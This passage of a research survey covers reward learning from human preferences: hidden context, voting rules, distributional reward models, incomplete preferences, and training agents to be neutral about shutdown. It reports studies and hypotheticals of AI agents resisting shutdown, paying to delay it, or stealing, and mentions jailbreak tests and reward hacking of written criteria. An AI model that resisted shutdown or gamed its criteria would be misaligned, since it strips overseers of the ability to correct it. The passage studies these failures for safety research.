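People's mistakes carry some information about how strong their preferences are. If each person followed a Bradley-Terry model with the values above, those who gain 1 would choose A 73% of the time, and those who lose 10 would almost never choose it. A would be chosen in only 44% of comparisons, and the reward model would correctly score B higher. But if people chose more consistently, as though the values were 5 and −50, A would again be chosen almost 60% of the time.

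### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's judgement but is not part of the reward model's input, including who the person is and which instructions they followed. In one of its examples, a company trains an assistant for US college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This benefits most users slightly but deprives low-income students of information they badly need.

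Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward learning with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers. If the model's predicted average win rate for an answer differs from the actual one, adjusting that answer's score improves the fit, so the two rates are equal at the best fit. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores rank answers by their actual average win rates. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score.

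The Borda count explains why the Bradley-Terry model ranked B first in the earlier example with win rates of 55%, 90% and 60%. B's average win rate was 67.5% and A's was 57.5%, although A beat both rivals.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. That can be a reasonable compromise, though critics say it rewards blandness. Many developers, knowingly or not, use a different rule because they replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the model. The model then ranks answers by how many other answers they beat, which would put A first.

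If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, ranking by Borda count gives the same order as ranking by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order by average value from comparisons affected by hidden context, even with unlimited data.

Borda counts also give people a reason to lie. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. B wins with a Borda count of 70%, against 60% for A. If the majority pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40% and A wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive, such as following the wishes of one person chosen at random.

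### Near-duplicates and reweighted losses

Language models often write the same answer in several slightly different ways, and these duplicates can change the Borda ranking. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 68%. A leads with an average win rate of 57.5%, against 56.5% for B. Adding a paraphrase of C that people like exactly as much as C raises A's average to 58.3% and B's to 60.3%, so B now leads even though people's preferences among A, B and C haven't changed.

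Halpern and colleagues describe a modified Bradley-Terry loss, developed by Procaccia and others, that prevents this. It multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers, where an answer's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. In the example, C and its paraphrase would share the weight that C had alone, and A would lead again. The method guarantees that adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the scores, provided people's choices also change little between similar answers. Developers still have to decide how to measure similarity. A poor measure might rate two medical answers as almost identical when they differ only in the word "not".

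Besides the problem of duplicates, the standard loss can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, so *The Sign Estimator* proposes an alternative.

### A distribution over scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. In distributional preference learning, the model might give an answer a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that people prefer A to B is then

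P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. A second version predicts the probability of each of several fixed scores. In both versions, the spread represents disagreement or other hidden context, so it does not disappear as the data grows.

A developer can use the spread to be cautious. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The dangerous answer should win 63% of comparisons because its mean is higher. But the lowest 1% of its scores fall below −5.0, while the lowest 1% of the refusal's scores fall below −0.2. A developer who ranks answers by this 1% cutoff would choose the refusal.

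The researchers tested this on a set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the reward model received no label showing which criterion applied. The researchers then tested the model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. For each prompt, the model scored a safe response and a harmful one.

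| Reward model | Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
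| Fixed set of scores, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution alone made the models slightly worse at rejecting harmful responses. When the researchers also used the cautious score, the best version cut the rate of choosing harmful responses from 25.1% to 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. The researchers tested the reward models only on fixed pairs of responses and did not train a chatbot against them. If developers know which instructions the annotators followed, they could instead train separate models for helpfulness and harm, as in Safe RLHF.

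The distributions also helped detect hidden context. In the version that used normal distributions, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from helpfulness comparisons alone and 77% when it learned from harmlessness comparisons alone, but only 53% when it learned from a mixture of the two.

But a distribution does not restore the lost information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In the normal version, any answer that wins more than half its comparisons with another has the higher mean, so A would still rank above B in the example where A's average value is −3.4. The cautious score could reverse this only if comparisons with other answers showed that people's scores for A varied widely.

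### What comparisons cannot reveal about annotators

A developer needs to know what groups want in order to treat them differently. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Annotators then split 50–50 on every pair, as they would if they were spread equally over all six possible rankings. If each anonymous person compares only one pair, the two populations look identical, even though B is everyone's second choice in the first. Asking each person to rank all three answers would distinguish them.

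Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that pairwise answers alone cannot identify the types of annotator when each person answers a limited number of questions, however many people take part. Rankings of three or more responses are enough, even if they are incomplete. Halpern and colleagues, however, report that two pairwise comparisons per person identify the types under some assumptions about the structure of preferences. Both results require developers to record which answers came from the same person.

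Knowing which comparisons came from the same person helps even without identifying anyone's type. Suppose half of the annotators are indifferent between responses A and B, and the other half score A higher by 2. The average gap is 1. If each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, A wins 50% of comparisons in the first half and 88% in the second, or 69% overall. A single model fitted to the pooled comparisons would infer a gap of only 0.80. Correcting this error requires an estimate of how much the gap varies between people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that standard estimation methods cannot obtain this estimate from anonymous comparisons, but that pairs of comparisons from the same person allow an approximate correction.

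Some disagreement does not reflect lasting differences between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers annotators who would call two answers equal but have to choose one. Their forced choices can look just like a real split of opinion.

### Mixtures, fairness and personal rewards

Even a developer who knew exactly what each group wanted would need a rule for combining the groups' preferences. The table shows a made-up example with two groups, in which people always choose the answer they value more.

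| Answer | Value to 60% of people | Value to 40% of people | Borda count | Average value | Value to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 60% | 1.8 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 40% | 4.6 | 1 |

Standard reward learning would choose A, whereas a rule that maximises average value would choose C and a rule that helps the worse-off group would choose B.

*Mixtures of models.* Learning a separate model for each type of annotator postpones this choice. Chidambaram and colleagues' method alternates between estimating which type each annotator belongs to and retraining each type's model. Suppose there are two equally common types, and an annotator makes three choices. If the first type's model gives each choice a probability of 0.8 and the second's gives each 0.4, the annotator belongs to the first type with a probability of 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.4³), or about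 89%, and their choices count mostly towards that type's model.

Halpern and colleagues describe another method that needs no information about individual annotators. It fits a small set of reward models so that the share of models preferring A to B matches the share of people who do. Three models, one for each ranking, exactly reproduce the cycle from the start of this section. However, different sets of models can match the same shares, so the models need not correspond to real groups. The method also does not determine which answer to give. Developers could show several answers, pick one model at random for each response, or match the model to the user.

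*Protecting the worst-off group.* Maximising the lowest group value selects a policy whose worst-off group does at least as well as the worst-off group under any other policy. Chidambaram and colleagues use a related rule based on regret, which is how far a group falls short of its own best answer. In the table, the smaller group's regret is 10 under A and 8 under B, while the largest regret under C is 2. Among single answers, minimising the largest regret therefore selects C, whereas maximising the lowest value selects B.

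Both rules need values on a scale that is comparable across groups. Bradley-Terry scores do not provide one, because a group that answers more consistently gets larger score gaps even if it cares no more about the outcome. Both rules also ignore group size, so a group of 1% has as much influence as one of 40%.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) aims for a weaker guarantee that doesn't require comparing groups. It treats their conflicting preferences as separate objectives and looks for policies that cannot be changed to help one group without hurting another. All three answers in the table meet this condition if a policy must always give the same answer. If the policy can mix answers, B fails the condition, because giving A 60% of the time and C 40% is worth 2.2 to the larger group and 4 to the smaller one.

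*Personalised rewards.* Giving A to the larger group and C to the smaller one would raise the average value to 5.8, more than any single answer achieves. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) develop rewards that vary between users. They argue that ordinary RLHF averages over people's differences, which makes the reward inaccurate and serves some groups poorly. Personalised methods typically use a handful of a user's comparisons to estimate a few numbers describing the user's tastes, then give these numbers to a shared reward model as an extra input.

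Personalisation removes the conflict only when one person's answer does not affect anyone else. Two users can each get the writing style they prefer, but wanting instructions for a dangerous chemical is not a harmless personal taste, because the answer could put other people at risk. Halpern and colleagues also warn that tailoring answers to each user could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

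### Rules chosen by axioms

Another approach comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Designers list axioms, which are properties that any acceptable rule should have, and then look for a rule that satisfies them. One of the least controversial axioms is unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. Ranking by Borda count satisfies this axiom.

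Real reward models can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other, because each answer's score cannot be set independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that this can happen when a model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features and is trained with the usual losses, including Bradley-Terry's.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how this happens with a single person and a limit on the total size of the weights. Suppose the person values an answer at 0.1 times its first feature plus its second. Three answers have these features:

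- A: (1, 0), worth 0.1 to the person
- B: (0, 0), worth 0
- C: (−0.01, 0.01), worth 0.009

The person ranks the three options A, C, B, from best to worst. In two of the three comparisons, A leads by about 1 on the first feature, so the best fit puts almost all the available weight on that feature. C then scores about −0.01, below B, even though the person prefers C. With several people, disagreement acts like a limit on the weights, because a model that gives a disputed pair very different scores predicts the dissenters' choices badly.

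More flexible models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some simple neural networks with limits on their parameters. They also prove that it holds for weighted sums in an idealised case where the compared answers differ equally often, and by the same amount, in every direction. Even then, the scores can contradict a consistent majority ranking. More balanced comparisons may help, but real data will not meet these conditions exactly.

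*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* instead replaces the loss with a voting rule that satisfies unanimity, agreement with a consistent majority ranking, and two further axioms. The analysis assumes that each annotator supplies a complete ranking, but typical training data contains only scattered comparisons.

The unanimity axiom also applies when the "voters" are written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy treat helpfulness and harmlessness as two voters. If unanimity fails, a response can earn a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

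### Distortion

Another way to judge a method is by how much average value it can lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half of the best possible average value. They assume that each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by their own Bradley-Terry model, with value differences multiplied by a constant β. A larger β means more consistent choices.

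They prove that Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, has a distortion of

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

With β = 5, this expression is about 2.5, so Nash learning achieves at least 39% of the best average. No method can guarantee a higher share when each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers. For RLHF without a KL limit, the proven upper bound on distortion is the square of this expression, about 6.4, which guarantees only 16% of the best average. When β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice that of Nash learning.

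Some loss is unavoidable because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer wins 99% of comparisons among the first group and 38% among the second, or 50% overall. Every pair therefore looks like a tie, even though the special answer has an average value of 0.20 and each of the others has an average value of 0.08.

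RLHF can do much worse when a KL limit keeps the policy close to its starting point. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between A or B and a popular answer C, which the starting policy almost never gives. The limit keeps the policy from giving C often, so it mainly chooses between A and B. But their scores depend almost entirely on how each did against C, so the scores can rank them in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. They leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the starting policy itself, which would be a fairer test of careful practice.

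The same analysis applies to public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices, so its top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. This is the worst case, and the theorems do not show how far off the actual rankings are.

Nash learning's guarantee covers the average over everyone, so a minority can still do badly. In the table with two groups, A beats both rivals 60% of the time, so Nash learning would always give A and the smaller group would get nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) seeks the same guarantee for several overlapping groups at once, using what a chatbot knows about each user to give different groups different mixtures of answers. Developers would have to specify the groups in advance.

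### When a richer representation exposes more conflict

Some of these proofs treat every answer as a separate option, but a reward model first converts answers into an internal representation and gives the same score to any it cannot tell apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, showed how this affects pooling. They measured how much worse a reward model predicts people's choices than a perfect predictor would, and split the difference exactly into two parts:

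excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. The agreement cost comes from the remaining pooled preferences that no single score can reproduce.

The cycle in which each answer beats the next two-thirds of the time illustrates both the embedding loss and the agreement cost. If the representation merges A with C, their win rates against B average 50%, which equal scores reproduce exactly. The agreement cost is then zero, but merging them causes an embedding loss of about 0.057 per comparison. If the representation separates all three answers, the embedding loss is zero, but the best scores still predict 50% for every pair, so the agreement cost is about 0.057.

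For representations in general, Dong and colleagues prove that

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2)P

where e is the average squared error in the win rates that merging causes, and P is a weighted probability that three random answers form a cycle. A cycle counts only if each of its win rates exceeds 50% by a chosen margin, and ℓ grows with that margin. As the representation gets richer, e can only fall or stay the same, while a lower limit on P can only rise or stay the same. Richer representations therefore lose less information but tend to expose more disagreements that no single score can rank.

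They tested this on people's ratings of jokes (the Jester dataset), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench), using existing language models to represent each item. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, though the evidence was weaker on MT-Bench.

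A minimum in total loss at an intermediate representation size probably reflects imperfect fitting. If each larger representation contains the smaller one, as the theorem assumes, a reward model that uses the larger one can always reproduce the smaller one's scores, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting its total loss could not be higher. A developer should therefore not simplify a representation just to hide disagreement. The theorem is better evidence that enlarging a reward model will not resolve conflicts between people as long as it still produces a single score.

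### Who chooses the rule

The main objection to all these methods is that choosing a pooling rule is a political decision that no model can make for its users. In the example with two groups, each answer wins under some reasonable rule, and more data would not show which rule is right. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* makes a similar point mathematically, showing that maximising average value, preventing dishonest voting and limiting harm are different ways of choosing from the same set of possible outcomes.

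Halpern and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that a single reward settles trade-offs between competing values but hides how it does so, and that the training objective alone is not enough to judge whether it has settled them well. But the objection does not justify standard RLHF, which also applies a pooling rule, whether or not its developers meant to choose one. The theory is still useful, because people with very different politics can agree to reject a method that ranks one answer above another when everyone prefers the second, or one that is said to maximise average value but does not.

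Developers also make political choices before they collect any comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares ballot design to writing instructions for annotators, formatting questions and selecting answers. The choice of annotators matters just as much. In the college example, most of the feedback came from high-income families. If the assistant was meant to serve all applicants equally, even a rule that measured every customer's wishes perfectly would give low-income students too little weight.

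Gans offers a practical reason to delay choosing the weights. Training a model on one fixed weighting of goals improves its results under that weighting but makes it less useful under others. Keeping each group's scores separate would let an elected body, a company's users or some other authority set the weights later and revise them, although someone would still have to decide which groups to count.

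## Leaving some options unranked

Someone choosing between careers as a surgeon and a cellist may be unable to say which is better. They may be indifferent, rating the two careers as exactly equal, or they may have no ranking at all. Preferences that leave some pairs unranked are called incomplete.

A sweetening test distinguishes indifference from the lack of a ranking by adding a small bonus to one option, such as an extra $500 a year for the surgeon. If the person was indifferent between the two careers, they will now choose the surgeon's job. If they are still undecided, even though they would always take the better-paid surgeon's job over the ordinary one, the two careers are unranked. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this a preferential gap.

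The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that things are comparable only in some respect. A stick may be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, in an example that Abel and colleagues quote, but it is not simply greater. A surgeon may save more lives and a cellist may create more beauty, but no common unit measures both. Chang calls options "on a par" when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal.

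The sweetening test is not conclusive. Someone who believes one career is better, but does not know which, may also remain undecided after a $500 bonus is added to one of them. A probability distribution over complete rankings would describe this person better than a ranking with gaps.

### Why scores leave no gaps

A single score cannot leave two options unranked. If the two careers have equal scores, any bonus puts the surgeon ahead, and if the scores differ, one career is already ahead. Scoring policies by expected return has the same limitation, because expected return is a single number. Subramani and colleagues define an objective as something that ranks every pair of policies, and they argue that all 17 of the formalisms they compare do this. Replacing a Markov reward with a reward machine or a temporal logic formula therefore doesn't make it possible to leave policies unranked.

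Giving each option a list of scores can leave some options unranked, as long as the scores aren't combined. If one option counts as better only when it dominates the other, (10, 0) and (4, 4) are unranked, and they stay unranked even if the first improves to (10.1, 0). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also suggests giving each option a range of values. An option worth between 3 and 7 would be unranked against one worth between 4 and 8.

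This approach becomes more complicated when outcomes depend on chance. An agent that compares averages prefers a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) to a certain (4, 4), even though it prefers neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) to (4, 4). This violates an axiom called Negative Dominance, under which one lottery is better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, when the range of outcomes is rich enough, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both this axiom and independence. The paper favours giving up independence.

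### What forced choices hide

Annotators who compare two answers usually have to pick one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that people who must choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to a system that learns from their choices, because they may choose differently each time.

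Suppose a person picks the surgeon's job over the cellist's half the time, and a better-paid surgeon's job over the cellist's half the time too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, all three jobs must then have equal scores. But the person always picks the better-paid surgeon's job over the ordinary one, so no set of scores fits all their choices. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this failure of inference. Letting people answer "incomparable", as Drago and colleagues do, would record the missing information.

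Benavoli and colleagues also study when an assistant that learns from a person's choices will leave decisions to that person. The assistant will always do so if the person is fully rational. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant will do so only if it represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. A reward model that gives each answer a single score does not represent this uncertainty.

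### Eckersley's argument from ethics

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Peter Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objectives that rank every outcome. His argument draws on theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's best-known puzzle shows the difficulty. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 10. Adding 100 people with a welfare of 4, whose lives are worth living, seems to make things no worse. Giving all 200 people a welfare of 8 then seems an improvement, since it raises the total and the average and removes the inequality. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. A complete, consistent ranking that allows every step has to rate this outcome above the original,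 which most people find hard to accept.

A ranking with gaps can avoid this conclusion. If the original 100 people and the enlarged population of 200 are unranked relative to each other, the enlarged population is no worse, but a population that improves on it need not be better than the original.

Eckersley also considers uncertainty over complete rankings and proves lower limits on how much uncertainty the theorems require. If no complete ranking satisfies all of *n* principles, every ranking breaks at least one, so the probabilities of breaking each principle add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has at least a 1/*n* chance of being broken, which is 25% for four principles.

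One could reply by rejecting one of the principles, as philosophers who accept the enormous population do. Leaving options unranked also creates a practical problem. A medical system that doesn't rank two treatments still has to do something, and waiting may be worse than either. Gaps in the ranking are most useful when the system can hand the decision to a person.

### Preferences that ignore the time of shutdown

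An agent that expects to achieve more by running for longer usually has a reason to resist shutdown, whatever its goal. To remove this reason, Thornley proposes giving the agent itself incomplete preferences. It would be trained to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

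Suppose training has gone wrong and an agent cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or spend one paperclip's worth of effort making an early shutdown less likely.

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares two outcomes only if shutdown comes at the same time in both, whether early or late. In each case, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip, so it allows shutdown.

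Ordinary indifference would not work. If an agent rated 3 paperclips with a late shutdown as equal to 1 paperclip with an early shutdown, and also as equal to 0 paperclips with an early shutdown, it would have to rate 1 and 0 paperclips as equal, and would stop caring about paperclips.

The argument also requires that the agent not give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Thornley gives the example of a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours would not bribe the seller to make one more likely. Thornley calls an agent neutral if it never gives anything up to shift probability between different times of shutdown.

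Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares a neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money, so you should not pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar objection by pointing out that people prefer paying and staying out of trouble to not paying and getting into trouble, whereas the agent has no preference between late and early shutdown.

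### What neutral agents give up

Neutral agents can still plan ahead. Suppose one action earns a user $1 now, and another earns nothing now but $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. In an extended version of the proposal, the agent adds up its utility for each possible shutdown time and ignores how its actions change the probabilities of those times. If shutdown before and after the next step get equal weight, the first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. This rule ranks all the options that Thornley expects a deployed agent to face, so leaving options unranked matters mainly in training.

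However, neutral agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent cares only about a user's bank balance, and can add $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it adds another $100. The chance of still running is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals, so the user can expect about $100 from working and $3 from stealing. But for either time of shutdown, stealing adds $1 more than working, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to value legality. The proposal therefore leaves the omission in the reward, but makes it easier to correct once somebody notices it.

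A neutral agent may also prepare in advance to resist shutdown only if it gets good news. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the news is good or bad. Bad news means a late shutdown with total earnings of $2. Good news means an 80% chance of an early shutdown with $2 and a 20% chance of a late one with $5. If, before the news arrives, the agent builds a robot that will cut the 80% to 20%, its average earnings when shutdown is late rise from $2.50 to $3.33. It earns $2 when shutdown is early either way, so it builds the robot if the cost is low enough. Thornley considers this unlikely to be a serious problem, because the agent must commit itself before it gets the news.

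Thorstad's main objection is that the proposal sacrifices too much performance. If delaying shutdown lets an agent collect more coins, an agent that chooses at random whether to delay will do so only half the time, however many coins it misses. Thorstad also doubts that the problem is severe enough to justify this loss. Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 older models and found that three of them ignored a shutdown they had been warned about in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. These results suggest that unclear instructions caused much of the behaviour, though they do not show how more capable agents would behave when the stakes are higher.

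### Training agents to choose a length at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a training method called DReST. An agent collects coins on a small grid, which also has a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times, and on run *i* it earns the following reward for a coin of value *c*:

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

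N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

With two possible lengths and λ at 0.9, if the first two runs were short, the multiplier on the third is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. The agent cannot tell which run it is on, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose between the lengths at random with equal probability, then collect as much as possible in the time available. The reward is still a single number, but it depends on earlier runs that the agent cannot see.

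The researchers measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same run length, to 1, for an agent equally likely to choose either. In one grid, agents trained with DReST scored 0.99 and ordinary agents scored 0.20. The DReST agents collected 90% of the coins available in their chosen length, while the ordinary agents collected 94%. In another grid, the coin available in a long run was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which means the agents chose each length at least 11% of the time. This resembles a sweetening test, though the researchers trained separate agents for each coin value.

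In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to neural networks and tested them on unfamiliar grids. Neutrality was 0.75 and 0.77 with two training algorithms, compared with 0 for ordinary training. The DReST agents also collected more of the available coins than ordinarily trained agents (74% compared with 67% and 64%), perhaps because acting at random reduced overfitting.

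They also trained language models, but later found that the order of the options had partly caused the results. An October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports new tests on four models with the options in random order. In training, each model chose whether to finish a task by an early or a late shutdown, and could choose a stronger or weaker result at either time. After DReST training, the models nearly always chose the stronger result, and their neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88.

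The more important test measured whether the models would accept worse work in return for a better chance of a late shutdown. In one prompt, a legal summary would score 3 if shutdown was early and 9 if it was late. Writing a script to manage the running time would lower these scores to 1 and 7 but raise the chance of a late shutdown from 35% to 75%. The expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would still refuse. The table shows how often the models accepted such trades. In the low-gain test, the expected score rose by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

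| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, ordinary training | Low-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST moved every model in the intended direction, although none had trained on prompts involving probabilities. More randomness alone would not explain this, because it could not move a rate from well above 50% to below 50%, as happened with two models in the low-gain test. The DReST models accepted only 3% to 8% of trades that also lowered the expected score.

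A neutral agent would never accept these trades, but every model accepted about two-thirds or more of them on the main test. Even gpt-oss-20b, the most neutral when choosing between lengths, accepted 75.4%. Either the training left some preference for longer runs, or these models do not follow the rule about paying to change the odds. The tests also did not measure whether a model would interfere with a real shutdown, because the prompts asked what it would do in a described situation.

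The researchers acknowledge that reliably giving an agent this pattern might be as hard as giving it the right goals. Thornley expects it to be easier, because a program can observe the length of a run exactly, whereas it is hard to measure everything people value.

### Giving shutdown strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose a different solution, in which obeying a shutdown instruction takes strict priority over every task. This is a lexicographic order, so it ranks all the options. It is also non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of success at the task can match the value of obeying. The value of shutting down also has to depend on the instruction, so that shutting down is better if the person says "shut down" and staying on is better if they say "stay on".

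They note that this dependence is hard to learn from preference data. If the data leave out the instruction, someone who wants the system on half the time and off half the time appears to have no preference between the two.

Recording the instruction would not be enough to reveal a strict priority. Suppose people always chose obedience over tasks worth up to 100 points. A bonus of 101 points for obeying fits these choices as well as an infinite bonus does, but an agent with the 101-point bonus would disobey for a task worth 102. A reward model with finite scores can learn only a finite bonus, so designers would have to build in the strict priority.

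### Money pumps

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that a trader could exploit an agent that has them. Suppose an agent owns A+, a slightly better version of A, and ranks neither against B. It may swap A+ for B, and then B for A. It now has something worse than it started with, and the trader has gained the difference. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, and Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses them to defend the axioms of rational choice. If competent agents learn to avoid exploitation, they might come to rank the options that were left unranked to keep them safe.

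Thornley and others reply that an agent can avoid this loss without ranking B. It only has to refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up. After trading A+ for B, it would refuse to trade B for A. Defenders of completeness object that options the agent can no longer choose should not affect its choice. This objection is about whether the rule is rational, and the rule still prevents the loss.

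Thornley's agents face a second version of the objection because they violate independence, even though they rank the options they meet in deployment. In the coin-toss example, the agent would pay to build the robot before hearing the news, but would choose not to resist shutdown after hearing good news. Such reversals also allow money pumps, and an agent might change its own preferences to prevent them, perhaps in a way that made it resist shutdown. Thornley answers that such changes would probably be difficult and take many resources, and that a neutral agent would make them in the way that used the fewest resources, which people would be likely to notice. This reply depends on how well people can monitor the agent.

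### Norms instead of preferences

Tan and colleagues accept that preferences can be incomplete but argue that even a complete and accurate record of them would be the wrong target for AI systems. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences change over time and between situations. Expected utility theory provides a test of whether preferences are consistent, but not of whether they are acceptable.

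They propose training each system to follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate. For example, a client might want an AI accountant to hide some income. A system that follows the client's preferences would do it, while one that follows the norms of accountancy would refuse, even if the client never changed their mind. A tutor or a medical assistant would have different norms, so developers would not need one ranking of outcomes for every system.

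This approach avoids merging everyone's wishes into one goal, but people disagree about norms too, and somebody has to decide who takes part in the negotiation. Developers also have to turn the norms into a training signal. Written criteria are the obvious choice, but policies trained on them have learned to satisfy the wording while giving worse answers. Tan and colleagues describe their proposal as a research agenda and still consider learned rewards suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale.
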